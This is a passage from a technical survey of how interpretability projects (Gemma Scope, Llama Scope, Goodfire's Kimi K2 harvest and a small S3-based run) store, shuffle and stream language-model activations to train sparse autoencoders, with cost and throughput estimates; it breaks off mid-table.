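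A server keeps fetching new batches into a buffer and discards the oldest to make room. Five SAEs that each need 1.2 GiB per second can share these batches, so the server reads about 1.2 GiB per second from the disks instead of 6, provided the SAEs run at similar speeds. The network still carries 6 GiB per second because each trainer receives its own copy of every batch.

Trainers can run at different speeds. A wider SAE takes longer per batch, a job may crash, and the computing cluster may suspend one job to make room for another. The server keeps going when a trainer falls behind, so that one slow trainer doesn't hold up the others. Each trainer records which batches it has processed, so the server can go through the data again and supply any that the trainer missed.

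Suppose a server has 1,000 batches and two trainers, one twice as fast as the other. If the server keeps pace with the fast trainer, that trainer receives all 1,000 batches on the first pass. The slow trainer can process only about 500 before the server reaches the end of its slice. On the second pass, the slow trainer skips the batches in its record and takes the other 500. It ends up with the same data in a different order, but this requires a second read from disk. If the slow trainer stops after 800 batches, they won't be the same 800 that the fast trainer saw first.

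Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that trainers may see different data or the same data in a different order, and consider this well worth the gain in efficiency. They did not measure how this variation affects the SAEs. It should matter little to someone who wants one good SAE, since each trainer receives samples of the same text. It matters more when comparing SAEs, because some differences between them may come from the data rather than the setting under study.

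This affects the SAEs that the Gemma Scope team trained to study how latents split into more specialized ones as an SAE grows. The team trained this series, with widths from 16,384 to 524,288, at one site in each of the two smaller models, and says its purpose is to compare SAEs of different widths trained on the same data. But the team also lists width as a cause of uneven speed, so these SAEs may not have seen exactly the same activations in the same order. A project that needs a strict comparison could make the server wait for every trainer, or number the batches and have all trainers follow the same sequence.

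### Shuffling a million activations at a time

The Gemma Scope team shuffled activations in buckets of about a million, whereas Anthropic used a full shuffle. By the formula in the previous section, bucket shuffling leaves each context with an average of about four activations in a batch. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results significantly, but say they did not check this systematically and would welcome further investigation.

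The practical advantage is that each bucket fits in one machine's memory. A million residual-stream activations from Gemma 2 9B take up 13.4 GiB, which is within the team's stated range for shard sizes. One shard may therefore be one shuffled bucket, although the paper doesn't say so. The program that runs the language model could fill a bucket, shuffle it and write it to disk once. Anthropic's method has to read and rewrite the whole stored dataset, and would have moved 20 PiB in each direction on every pass.

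Reading from several servers may provide some of the mixing that the buckets leave out. A trainer that read a site's files in sequence would draw 244 consecutive batches from one bucket before reaching new contexts. If it takes batches from several servers in turn, consecutive batches come from distant parts of the dataset. Each batch still has as many activations from one context, but the trainer avoids a long run of batches from the same few documents. The paper describes the slices as a way to read in parallel and does not discuss this effect.

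### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a second collection for Gemma 3, a newer family of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times the 2024 total, and more than a trillion trained parameters. It doesn't break down the 110 petabytes by model or specify how much of that is activations.

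McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give the technical details in a separate paper, *Gemma Scope 2*. They largely kept the 2024 training method and describe only the parts that differ.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage precision | 32-bit | Not stated |
| Tokens per SAE | 4, 8 or 16 billion | Not stated |
| Shuffle | Buckets of about a million | Same method |
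| Data serving | Shared servers for each site | Not described |
| Text for base models | Like Gemma 1's pretraining data | Like Gemma 3's pretraining data |
| Total storage | About 20 PiB (22.5 PB) | About 110 PB |

The paper says it covers only differences, which, taken literally, implies that precision, token counts and servers stayed the same. The total isn't enough to confirm this, because the same number of petabytes would hold twice as many tokens at 16 bits as at 32. The paper reports no comparison with a full shuffle, so the question that Lieberum and colleagues raised in 2024 remains open.

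Part of the increase comes from broader coverage. The first collection had SAEs for every layer of two models, the larger with 9 billion parameters. The second covers every layer of five models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and includes versions for the chat models. It also adds transcoders at every layer, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP layer from its input. Training a transcoder from a cache therefore requires both sets of activations.

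The data for chat models changed too. In 2024 the team added Gemma's conversation markers to ordinary pretraining documents and trained new SAEs on the resulting activations. For Gemma Scope 2, the models generated responses to prompts from public collections of conversations, and the team finetuned the existing SAEs on activations from those exchanges. Generating responses is an extra step, but a project that saves the text only has to do it once and can later regenerate the activations with an ordinary forward pass over the saved conversations.

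The new training loss weakens one of the original arguments for a cache. McDougall and colleagues replaced the penalty on every active latent with one that grows as the number of active latents moves away from a target $L^*$:

$$\frac{2\lambda}{L^*}\left(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L^*\right)^2$$

A researcher can now target about 50 active latents by setting $L^*$ to 50, and should need fewer trial runs to reach that number. Lieberum and colleagues would have generated activations on the fly if, among other conditions, they had chosen their settings in advance. Researchers may still want to retrain for other reasons, such as a change in architecture or a failed run.

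Gemma Scope 2 also includes models that learn from several layers at once. For each language model in the family, the team trained crosscoders on four layers. Crosscoders are relatives of the SAE that reconstruct activations from several layers together. For the two smallest language models, the team also trained cross-layer transcoders on all layers. Every training example must then combine activations of the same token from all the layers involved. When a project shuffles its stored activations, it has to apply the same shuffle to every layer or store an identifier with each activation, so that activations of the same token can still be matched. Its servers must also deliver matching batches. The paper does not explain how the team did this.

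Multi-layer models also read more data per step. McDougall and colleagues note that the size of an input batch grows in proportion to the number of layers, while computation, if done straightforwardly, grows with the square of that number. A model with four times as many layers would need four times the data but sixteen times the arithmetic, so the disks would have more time to deliver each byte. The team's sparse routines, which skip inactive latents, made computation grow at roughly the same rate as the data. Storage therefore still has to deliver about as many bytes per unit of computation as it does for a single layer.

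## Training one small autoencoder from a cache in cloud storage

A project with a single rented GPU can use the same approach as Google DeepMind on a cache about ten thousand times smaller. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an SAE for GPT-2 small that trained in 26 minutes while reading its activations from Amazon's S3 storage service. According to the author, this usually takes three to four hours and far more GPU power. The speedup required both the cache and a type of SAE that takes much less computation to train.

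The machine came from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* lists its specifications. The cache sizes and the cost are calculated because the author doesn't state them.

| | |
|---|---|
| Model and site | GPT-2 small, output of the 10th layer |
| Text | OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages |
| Activations in the cache | 678 million (2.08 TB) |
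| Activations used for training | 300 million (0.92 TB) |
| SAE | 24,576 latents in 32 groups |
| Machine | g4dn.8xlarge: one NVIDIA T4 GPU with 16 GB of memory, 32 virtual processors, 128 GiB of main memory |
| Training time | 26 minutes, not counting generation |
| Cost of training | About $0.94 |

The cost assumes the list price of $2.176 per hour in Vantage's *g4dn.8xlarge*. Holori's *AWS g4dn.8xlarge Price* gave the same figure in June 2026.

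### Filling the cache

The author generated the activations on a g4dn.2xlarge, a smaller machine with the same GPU, and uploaded them to an S3 bucket (a named container for files) in the same AWS region. Uploading was faster than running GPT-2 small, so with a little multithreading it didn't slow down generation.

Each megabyte of the cache holds about 350 activations, which implies that they are stored as 32-bit numbers. A mebibyte would hold 341 activations at 32 bits per number and twice as many at 16 bits.

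### From the bucket to the GPU

Reading the cache was harder than writing it. To read 300 million activations in 26 minutes, the training program needed 192,000 activations per second. At 3,072 bytes each, that is 591 megabytes per second. The author reports about 550. The difference comes from rounding and from whether a megabyte is counted as 1,000,000 or 1,048,576 bytes.

Each activation is stored in a large file on S3, and a program must request the part of the file that contains it. The author first tried boto3, Amazon's Python library for its cloud services, and the AWS command-line program, but neither sustained more than 250 megabytes per second. The author then sent requests directly to S3's HTTP interface and reached more than 1,000 megabytes per second.

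Sending one request at a time would have been much too slow. According to AWS's *Best practices design patterns*, S3 typically takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to start sending data. A program can hide this delay by having many requests open at once. The number it needs is

$$\text{open requests} = \frac{\text{target rate} \times \text{time per request}}{\text{bytes per request}}$$

Suppose each request fetches 8 megabytes and takes a quarter of a second. A program that waits for each request to finish before sending the next gets 32 megabytes per second. Reaching 1,000 megabytes per second takes about 31 requests open at once. AWS's *Performance design patterns for Amazon S3* recommends this kind of parallel download. It also recommends reusing connections, because setting up a new one takes time.

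The author ran multiple download processes with Python's multiprocessing library. Within each process, the library aiohttp kept many requests open, so the process could handle data from one request while it waited for others. Handling the data also takes processor time. The standard version of Python lets only one thread in a process execute Python code at any moment, so using several processor cores for this work requires several processes, each with its own copy of Python.

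Switching from encrypted to unencrypted connections raised the speed by about another 40%, presumably because the processors no longer had to decrypt the data. Going without encryption is reasonable for activations that anyone can download, but a company that caches activations from a private model or confidential text would probably want to keep it.

Separate processes have separate memory, so the process training the SAE can't directly read the activations that the others download. Python can send data between processes, but usually by copying it, and here it would have to copy more than half a gigabyte every second. The author avoided this with a PyTorch function that places a large block of memory where every process can use it. Each download process writes its activations into a contiguous part of the block, and the training process reads them from there. Any design like this also has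 to track which parts are full, so that the training process doesn't read activations that are still arriving.

The shared block could also serve as a shuffling buffer. If it used half of the machine's memory, it would hold about 22 million activations. By the formula for partial shuffles, with contexts of 1,024 tokens and batches of 4,096, each context would contribute an average of 0.2 activations to a batch, compared with 4 for Gemma Scope's buckets. The post doesn't describe how the author ordered the activations.

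In the last step, the training process copies each batch to the GPU, which updates the SAE and discards the activations.

### The GPU was still the slowest step

The author expected reading the data to limit training speed, and tests on an A100, a much faster GPU than the T4, suggested the same. On the T4, though, the downloads could supply data almost twice as fast as the SAE could train on it.

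| Step | Megabytes per second | Activations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Download with Amazon's standard tools | up to 250 | up to 87,500 |
| Download with the author's program | over 1,000 | over 350,000 |
| Training an ordinary SAE on the T4 | 50 | 17,500 |
| Training the SAE the author used | 550 | 192,000 |

The ordinary SAE in the third row keeps the $k$ largest latents, as the SAEs of Gao and colleagues do. At 17,500 activations per second, it would have taken 4.8 hours to train on 300 million activations. Amazon's standard tools could have delivered activations five times as fast as the SAE used them, so the faster download program would have made no difference.

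The author instead trained a Switch SAE, which the post credits to Anish Mudide. It divides the latents into groups called experts, and a small network called a router sends each activation to one of them. With 24,576 latents in 32 experts, an activation passes through only 768 latents. This cuts the total number of multiplications, including the router's, by a factor of about 30, but the measured speed rose by a factor of 11. Part of the gap may come from work that doesn't shrink with the number of active experts, such as updating the SAE's 38 million weights after each batch.

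With this SAE, the download program did matter, because at 250 megabytes per second the run would have taken about 57 minutes instead of 26. The author expects a larger GPU to train two to four times faster, which would require 1,100 to 2,200 megabytes per second. That is faster than the download speed the author measured, so reading from the cache could become the slowest step on such a GPU.

The machine could read faster than it did in this run, but not at the author's theoretical estimate of at least 10,000 megabytes per second, because AWS lists its network connection at 50 gigabits (6,250 megabytes) per second. The author also says S3 limits how much data it sends per prefix, and treats a prefix as a file. In AWS's documentation, a prefix is the first part of a file's name, which many files can share, and the published figure is a request rate of at least 5,500 reads per second for each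 prefix. This run needed about 74 requests per second at 8 megabytes each, so a single prefix would have been enough.

In the Switch design, an activation can use only the latents in its expert, so if two experts need the same feature, each has to learn it separately. The router may also send few or no activations to some experts. In the author's early attempts, more than 30% of latents were dead until the author added a loss term that discourages routing to only a few experts.

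The author reports that the final SAE has a low share of dead latents, and a reconstruction loss and number of active latents similar to those of Gao and colleagues. The similar number of active latents is weak evidence of quality, because this type of SAE fixes that number in advance. The author gives no figures for the comparison in the text, but published the training logs and code. The single run shows that a 16-gigabyte GPU can train from S3 at this speed, but not whether the latents are as easy to interpret as those of an ordinary SAE, or whether the same ones would appear in a second run.

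### Generating the activations on the same machine

The author's figure of three to four hours is for other people's runs, which used different hardware and different SAEs. A fairer comparison would train the same SAE on the same machine while generating activations on the fly. The author didn't do this or report how fast GPT-2 small ran, but the other measurements allow a rough estimate.

Training an ordinary SAE of this size takes 12 × 768 × 24,576 FLOP per activation, or about 0.23 billion. The T4 processed 17,500 activations per second, so it was sustaining about 4 trillion FLOP per second. Producing an activation at layer 10 takes about 0.14 billion FLOP. If GPT-2 small ran with the same efficiency, it would produce 28,000 activations per second, or 300 million in three hours.

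| Time to train one SAE on 300 million activations | Generated on the fly | Read from an existing cache |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 7.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Switch SAE | 3.4 hours | 26 minutes |

On these estimates, the cache alone would save 38% of the time, the Switch SAE alone 56%, and the two together 94%. The Switch SAE takes so little compute to train that nearly all the remaining work is running the language model, which a cache removes. The forward pass may well run faster than estimated here, especially with 16-bit arithmetic. If it were four times as fast, training the Switch SAE would take about 71 minutes with activations generated during training, still nearly three times as long as with activations read from the cache.

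Here too, caching saves time only from the second SAE onward, because the first takes about 3.4 hours with or without a cache. Each later SAE takes about three hours less, which saves $6.50 at this machine's price. Keeping the 300 million activations on S3 costs about $0.66 per day, so the saving from one more SAE pays for roughly ten days of storage. With the faster forward pass, it would pay for two or three days. Generating the activations on a smaller machine with the same GPU, as the author did, should also lower the saving.

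### Object storage or an attached disk

S3 is an object store, so programs fetch files from it by name over the network. AWS also offers Elastic Block Store (EBS), which provides virtual disks that users attach to rented machines and read like ordinary drives. With EBS, the author would not have needed the download program. To share an EBS disk, its owner saves a copy called a snapshot, and other users create their own disks from it.

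The author wanted other researchers to be able to train SAEs on small machines without loading a language model, and thought S3 was better suited to this. Sharing data through EBS is much less common, and the author found no clear documentation of how long making a snapshot takes. EBS was also more expensive:

| | Price in the post | Cost for the full cache |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | $0.79 per TB per day | $1.49 per day |
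| EBS snapshot | $1.71 per TB per day | $3.24 per day |
| EBS disk reading 1,000 MB per second | about $11.00 per day | $6.34 per day |

The last column uses current list prices for S3 and the EBS disk, and the author's price for the snapshot. S3's rate in northern Virginia was $0.023 per gigabyte per month in September 2026, the same as the author's figure. AWS's *Amazon EBS volume types* lists the disk's type, gp3, at $0.08 per gigabyte per month, plus $0.04 per month for each megabyte per second of throughput above 125. AWS may charge extra if the disk has to handle more than 3,000 operations per second.

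AWS's *Comparing Amazon EBS volume types gp2 and gp3* listed the same gp3 rates in July 2024, so a price cut doesn't explain the gap between $6.34 and the author's $11. The author may have priced a larger disk of about 3.6 terabytes, which would cost $11 per day.

An EBS disk costs money only while it exists, so the disk for a 26-minute run would cost about 11 cents, plus the charge for the time it takes to create and fill it. The snapshot is the ongoing expense, and it costs about twice as much as S3. Two researchers training at the same time would each need a gp3 disk, while any number of machines can read from one S3 bucket.

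For this run, either would have been fast enough. In 2024 a gp3 disk could deliver at most 1,000 mebibytes per second. AWS has since doubled that limit, but the increase would barely help here because a g4dn.8xlarge can read only about 1,190 megabytes per second from all its EBS disks together. Its ordinary network connection, which carries data from S3, is about five times as fast.

The author doesn't discuss the machine's solid-state drive, which holds about 900 gigabytes and comes at no extra charge. The training data would just about fill it in 32-bit precision and take up about half of it in 16-bit. A researcher training several SAEs in a row could copy the activations to the drive once and reuse them. AWS erases the drive when the machine stops, so the permanent copy would still have to be somewhere else.

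S3 is this cheap only if the GPU is in the same AWS region as the bucket. AWS's *Amazon S3* lists no transfer charge in that case, and requests cost $0.0004 per thousand, or about 5 cents for the whole run at 8 megabytes per request. Sending the 0.92 terabytes from Oregon to northern Virginia costs about $17, or 18 times the cost of the training. Sending it over the internet costs roughly $70 at the rate AWS gives for Ireland, and the receiving machine would need a connection of nearly 5 gigabits per second to keep up with the SAE's training. The bucket's owner pays these charges unless they set the bucket to bill whoever downloads the data. For a university group with its own GPUs, regenerating GPT-2 small's activations locally would probably be cheaper than downloading them even once.

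## Llama Scope: generating activations during training

Llama Scope stores no activations. He and colleagues, from the research group OpenMOSS, ran Llama-3.1-8B while training their SAEs and discarded the activations after use, the opposite of Google DeepMind's choice for Gemma Scope. Their collection, released in October 2024, has 256 SAEs. It covers four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,768 and 131,072 latents at each. (At one of the four positions, the SAE is a transcoder.)

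Llama Scope generates activations during training because they take up much more space than tokens. The team counts 8 KiB for each activation and 2 bytes for each token, a factor of 4,096. This equals Llama's activation width because the model ran in bf16, which also uses 2 bytes per number. Llama's vocabulary actually needs 17 bits per token, so the factor is about 3,900 if the tokens are packed as tightly as possible and 2,048 if they are stored as ordinary 4-byte integers.

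Caching the activations needed to train all 256 SAEs would take about a petabyte of storage per billion tokens. Training uses four vectors per layer, or 128 per token, and each vector takes 8 KiB, so each token needs about a megabyte.

### A buffer that is never emptied

Training works as a loop between a producer, the language model, and a consumer, the SAE:

1. Llama processes text until its activations fill the buffer.
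2. The SAE trains on activations drawn from the buffer in random order, until it has used half of them.
3. Llama processes new text and refills the empty half.
4. The program shuffles the whole buffer, old activations and new, and returns to step 2.

Keeping half of the activations in the buffer at each refill lets them mix with new ones in later batches. If SAE training used up the whole buffer before each refill, activations from different fills would never mix.

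After each shuffle, every activation has a 50% chance of being used in that cycle, however long it has been in the buffer. Half of the new activations therefore leave in their first cycle, a quarter in their second and an eighth in their third. Activations stay for two cycles on average, but about one in a thousand is still there after ten.

Suppose the buffer holds a million activations and the SAE trains on batches of 4,096, so that each cycle has 122 batches. The 1,024 activations of one context would leave the buffer like this:

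| Cycle | Activations used | Average per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 128 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| All later cycles | 64 | 0.3 or less |

The first row matches the earlier formula for a pool that the SAE uses up completely, and later cycles are better mixed. To get an average, take a buffer of $B$ activations, batches of $b$ and contexts of $L$ tokens. A fraction $1/2^j$ of the context leaves in cycle $j$, when about $L/2^{j-1}$ of its activations are still in the buffer. The average activation therefore shares its batch with about

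$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^j} \times \frac{L}{2^{j-1}} \times \frac{b}{B} \;=\; \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{L\,b}{B}$$

others from its own context. In the example this is 2.8, compared with 4.2 for a pool of the same size that the SAE empties before each refill. So half-refilling mixes as well as a pool 1.5 times as large, without the extra memory. It wastes very little, since the only activations never used are the ones left in the buffer when training ends.

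$B/L$ is the number of contexts in the buffer, so by this formula mixing depends on how many contexts the buffer holds relative to the batch size. With contexts of 256 tokens instead of 1,024, the same memory gives four times better mixing, but the SAE never learns from activations that reflect more than 256 tokens of text.

The buffer can't make up for a badly ordered corpus, so the documents still need shuffling before the forward pass. On average, an activation stays in the buffer while the SAE trains on about 750,000 others, a tiny fraction of the billions in a run.

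### What waits while the models take turns

The loop alternates between refilling the buffer with Llama and training the SAE, and never does both at once. If the buffer again holds a million activations, the site is halfway up the model, and the accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as assumed for Gemma Scope, refilling half the buffer takes about 10 seconds. Training on that half takes about 2 seconds with 32,768 latents and 8 seconds with 131,072. The smaller SAE therefore trains for only about a sixth of the time.

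On a shared GPU, this wastes little compute because one of the two models is always running. Putting them on separate GPUs to run at the same time would shorten the run but not reduce the GPU hours. With one GPU for each, the smaller SAE's GPU would work for 2 seconds and then sit idle for 8 until more activations were ready. Keeping all the GPUs busy would take about five running Llama for each one training the SAE.

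The serial loop ties up memory because both models and the buffer stay loaded throughout. Llama's weights take up about 16 gigabytes in bf16, and a million activations take up 8. The larger SAE has 1.07 billion weights. If it trains in fp32 with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, the weights, gradients and averages need about 17 gigabytes. The total of 41 gigabytes fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU, with room for temporary results. A program that reads only a middle layer can also skip loading the upper half of Llama.

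Larger runs have to divide this work among GPUs. OpenMOSS's training code arranges the GPUs in a grid, with data parallelism along one side and model parallelism along the other. On eight GPUs, a two-by-four grid would hold two copies of the SAE, each split over four GPUs. The two groups can process different text, so each can fill its own buffer. Within a group, all four GPUs need the same activations, so they must either share the work of running Llama and exchange the results, or each repeat the same forward pass. When Gemma Scope split an SAE over several chips, those chips also needed the same activations, but they received them from a server instead of from a model running on the same hardware.

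### Sharing a forward pass

The computation needed to repeat forward passes depends on how many SAEs train on the activations from each pass. The table shows estimates for all 256 Llama Scope SAEs, in billions of FLOP for each token that every SAE trains on. The estimates use the dense count and assume that a pass to a single layer stops halfway up the model on average.

| Forward passes | Running Llama | Training the SAEs | Total |
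|---|---|---|---|
| One for each SAE | 2,050 | 1,030 | 3,080 |
| One for each layer, shared by its eight SAEs | 260 | 1,030 | 1,290 |
| One for the whole collection | 16 | 1,030 | 1,050 |

If each SAE needs a separate forward pass, running Llama takes two thirds of the computation. Sharing each pass among the SAEs in one layer saves 88% as much computation as sharing it across the whole model, and is far easier to arrange. A layer's eight SAEs, with their gradients and optimizer data, need about 86 gigabytes, and four buffers of a million activations each need another 33, so two or three large GPUs could hold everything. Sharing across the whole model would require a terabyte for the buffers and nearly three terabytes for the SAEs.

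At $3 per accelerator hour, generating activations would cost about $4,300 for every billion tokens with a separate pass for each SAE, or about $530 with one pass per layer. Storing the petabyte of activations from those tokens would cost about $21,000 a month in the cloud at $20 per terabyte, or about $350 a month on bare drives that last five years. Regenerating activations is clearly cheaper for a team that rents its storage, even with a separate pass for each SAE. A team with its own disks would save money by storing them if it trained the SAEs one by one, but much less if it trained all the SAEs for a layer together.

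SAEs at the same site are the easiest to train together because they can all use one buffer. Training five SAEs with 32,768 latents on a shared pass takes a third of the computation of five separate runs. With 131,072 latents it takes a little over half, because the SAEs themselves account for more of the computation.

Sharing also gives every SAE the same activations in the same order, which Gemma Scope's servers didn't guarantee. The drawback, as in the estimate for Gemma Scope, is that all the SAEs have to run in step. Llama Scope used a variant of the TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest latents, to set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for the right penalty. This removes one of Google DeepMind's reasons for a cache.

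### Four layers from one pass

More recently, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used each pass through the model to supply activations for SAEs at several layers. They wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions a person could check. They further trained Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents on residual stream activations from layers 7, 13, 17 and 22 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained some SAEs on the original model's activations and others on those of versions finetuned as detectors, with four SAEs for each of five combinations of model and text.

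The team trained the four SAEs of each combination at the same time. Layers are numbered from zero, so a pass to layer 22 goes through 23 layers and produces the other three sets of activations on the way. Four separate passes, each stopping at its own layer, would go through 63 layers in total, so sharing one pass cuts the work of running Gemma by a factor of 2.7. Training all 20 SAEs took 185 hours on NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

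For each refill, the program samples a pool of documents and groups them by length before running the model, presumably because a batch of equally long documents needs little padding. It then puts the activations into a buffer of one million tokens, shuffles them and draws the training batches. Dugan and colleagues describe the result as a "reasonably uniform shuffle" and don't report testing other buffer sizes. Sharing across layers saves computation, but it means storing four vectors of 2,304 numbers for each token, so a million tokens take up 37 gigabytes in fp32.

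Llama Scope contradicts itself about storage. The main text says the team cached the activations of all tokens and shuffled them across the whole dataset, but the appendix says that a full shuffle would need too much disk space and that the buffer makes a cache unnecessary. The appendix is probably right, since it explains the procedure in detail.

Generating activations during training suits this project because each finetuned detector produces different activations. A cache from the original Gemma would be useless for training SAEs on a detector, so the team would have needed a new cache for each model.

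### A cache that feeds a buffer

A buffer can also read activations from files instead of a running model. Elimadi (2026) used this method to train SAEs on GPT-2 small in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. Elimadi compares ordinary versions of the model with versions trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs, to see whether the latter are easier to take apart and understand.

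For each version, Elimadi ran the language model once and wrote the activations entering block 8 to disk as bf16 shards. The training program mixes activations from different shards in a buffer of about 500,000 and refills it whenever the SAE has used half. Each SAE has 12,288 latents and trains once on 300 million activations, in 73,242 batches of 4,096.

The cache for one version takes up only 461 gigabytes, and the buffer less than 0.8. Each refill reads 384 megabytes, enough for 61 batches. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives the average activation 5.6 companions from the same context, twice as many as with a million-token buffer. Mixing shards may lower this number. A program that reads from files can fill its buffer from distant parts of the corpus at once, and if the activations within each shard are already shuffled, it can take a few from each context at a time. A running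 model has to process each context from the beginning and produces all of that context's activations together.

Elimadi trained three SAEs with different random seeds on each cache, so each cache saved two forward passes over 300 million tokens. The model is so small that these two passes would take only about three minutes at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or half an hour at a tenth of that speed.

The greater benefit is control over the experiment. All three SAEs for a version learn from the same stored activations, so differences between them can't come from the data, apart from its order. Elimadi also recorded a hash of the model's weights with each cache to show which version of the model produced the activations. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file does. This is a sensible precaution because the study's seven versions were trained from the same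 starting weights and their activations all have the same shape, so loading the wrong cache would not cause a visible error.

This control matters most for the first of the study's three comparisons, how accurately the SAEs reconstruct each version's activations, because the difference there is small. The SAEs for the more robust version had a mean squared error of 1.129, 2.7% lower than the 1.160 for the ordinary version. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.001 and 0.002, so the difference is far larger than the variation between runs. Both versions went through the same buffer and rounding to bf16, so the loading method is unlikely to have produced the difference, though it may have shifted both numbers.

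### What the open libraries do by default

Most researchers don't write this loop themselves. The trainer in SAELens, a widely used open-source library, accepts batches of activation vectors from any source, whether a running model or a set of files. For vectors that arrive in document order, the library provides a `mixing_buffer` function. Like Llama Scope's buffer, it fills, shuffles its contents, outputs half as batches, keeps the other half and refills.

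SAELens normally generates activations by running the language model during training. It can also read cached activations, but in the version shown in its documentation, the user has to turn this on and specify where the files are. In the tutorial *Training SAEs*, the program also downloads the text as training proceeds.

The user sets the buffer's size indirectly, by choosing how many batches of text it holds and how many contexts are in each batch. The number of batches is set with `n_batches_in_buffer`, according to comments in the SAELens tutorial. The tutorial uses 64 batches of 16 contexts with 256 tokens each, which comes to 262,144 activations. When the library creates a buffer for an existing SAE, the default is much smaller, with 8 batches of 8 contexts.

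The library dictionary_learning also generates activations during training and refills its buffer when less than half remains. Its default buffer holds 30,000 contexts of 128 tokens, or 3.84 million activations. For Llama-3.1-8B in bf16 these would take 31 gigabytes, so users of larger models may need a smaller buffer. The training function accepts a list of SAE configurations and trains the SAEs on the same batches, so they share each forward pass.

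The formula for a half-refilled buffer gives very different results for these settings. The table assumes a batch size of 4,096 for SAELens and uses dictionary_learning's default of 8,192.

| Buffer | Contexts held | Others from the same context in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens, default for an existing SAE | 64 | 43 |
| SAELens, tutorial | 1,024 | 2.7 |
| dictionary_learning, default | 30,000 | 0.2 |

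The smallest buffer may be good enough for inspecting a finished SAE, but using its settings for training would produce poorly mixed batches. If activations from the same context had a correlation of 0.1, such a batch would be equivalent to about 780 independent activations under the earlier estimate, compared with about 3,200 for the tutorial's buffer. Context length does not affect the first row, because a longer context enlarges the buffer by the same factor.

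An example in the SAELens documentation trains an SAE on a GPT-2 model that classifies film reviews. It pads short reviews to 256 tokens and passes every position to the buffer, including the padding. A real run should remove the padding activations, as Gemma Scope did before writing its cache.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, takes the strictest approach in its library sparsify, which computes all activations during training and has no option to cache them on disk. This lets it handle very large models and datasets without using storage for activations. Its developers acknowledge that trying several settings on the same model and text is slower without a cache, and say they may add one. Sparsify can reduce repeated computation by training SAEs for many layers in the same forward pass.

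## Kimi K2 Thinking: harvesting activations through an inference server

Llama Scope's loop, in which a language model and an SAE take turns on the same hardware, needs enough memory for both. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weights reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and fills most of the memory of a machine with eight GPUs. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in February 2026, describes how Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from one layer of this model overnight, stored them, and trained an SAE on them. To collect the activations, Goodfire modified an inference server, a program built to run large models for many users at once.

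### What the server adds

The first obstacle is memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* says the company trained the model to run with most of its weights rounded to 4 bits. At that precision, a trillion weights occupy about 500 gigabytes. A research library that unpacks them to bf16 needs 2 terabytes, or 15 GPUs with 140 gigabytes each. The default setup in vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a deployment guide for an open-source inference server, is eight H200 GPUs, each with about that much memory.

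The second obstacle is speed. All but one of the model's 61 layers contain 384 blocks of weights called experts, and each token passes through eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. Each token therefore uses only 32 billion parameters, but the GPUs have to read an expert's weights from memory whether one token needs them or hundreds do. The average expert processes 21 tokens in a pass over 1,024 and 341 in a pass over 16,384, so each read serves 16 times as many tokens in the larger pass. An inference server can run large passes by combining tokens from many documents.

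A harvest can also skip generation, the slowest part of a server's usual job. A model generates tokens one after another, but it can read existing text in parallel, a step called prefill, which is all Goodfire used. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) recorded all layers of Llama-3.1-8B while it wrote single answers on four GPUs, at 20 to 25 tokens per second. Collecting 3 billion tokens at 25 per second would take almost four years.

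If the text includes the model's own answers, the project has to generate them beforehand. Goodfire mentions this option but doesn't say how much of its text came from the model or how long any generation took.

### Off the GPUs without stopping them

Goodfire split the model over eight GPUs by tensor parallelism, so each GPU computes only part of each layer's result. At the end of the layer, the GPUs add up their parts, and all eight then hold the same complete residual stream.

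Goodfire copies the activations at that point, so it doesn't have to write code to join the parts. Copying from all eight GPUs would store everything eight times, and the reported cache size is consistent with a single copy. This choice makes some sites harder to copy from. For example, the outputs of individual attention heads, one of the sites Gemma Scope used, stay divided among the GPUs.

From there, the activations reach the disk in four steps:

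1. The GPU copies them into a staging buffer in its own memory, which takes little time because the data never leaves the GPU.
2. The server adds a short record to a queue in main memory. The record identifies the staged data, the text it came from, and a signal that marks the copy as complete.
3. A separate thread waits for the signal and moves the data to pinned main memory, a region that the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can transfer data to it directly.
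4. Another thread sorts the activations by document, compresses them and writes them to disk.

The model can start on the next batch after step 2. Goodfire warns that waiting for transfers between GPU and main memory is the quickest way to make a server slow, but for a single layer, a slow disk would probably slow it more. At Goodfire's speed, a pass over 16,384 tokens takes 1.2 seconds and produces 235 megabytes of bf16 activations. Copying them to main memory at 20 gigabytes per second takes 12 milliseconds, about 1% of that time. Writing them to a hard drive at 200 megabytes per second takes another 1.2 seconds, which would halve the speed if the model had to wait.

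Buffers only cover temporary delays. A 10-gigabyte buffer in main memory could keep the pipeline running for about 50 seconds after the disk stopped. If the disk wrote activations more slowly on average than the model produced them, the buffer would eventually fill and the model would have to wait.

### Matching activations to their tokens

The server's batching mixes up the documents. It joins short texts into one long row of tokens and cuts long texts into chunks. Suppose that each pass holds 4,096 tokens and the server receives documents A, B and C, with 3,000, 500 and 6,000 tokens:

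| Pass | Contents |
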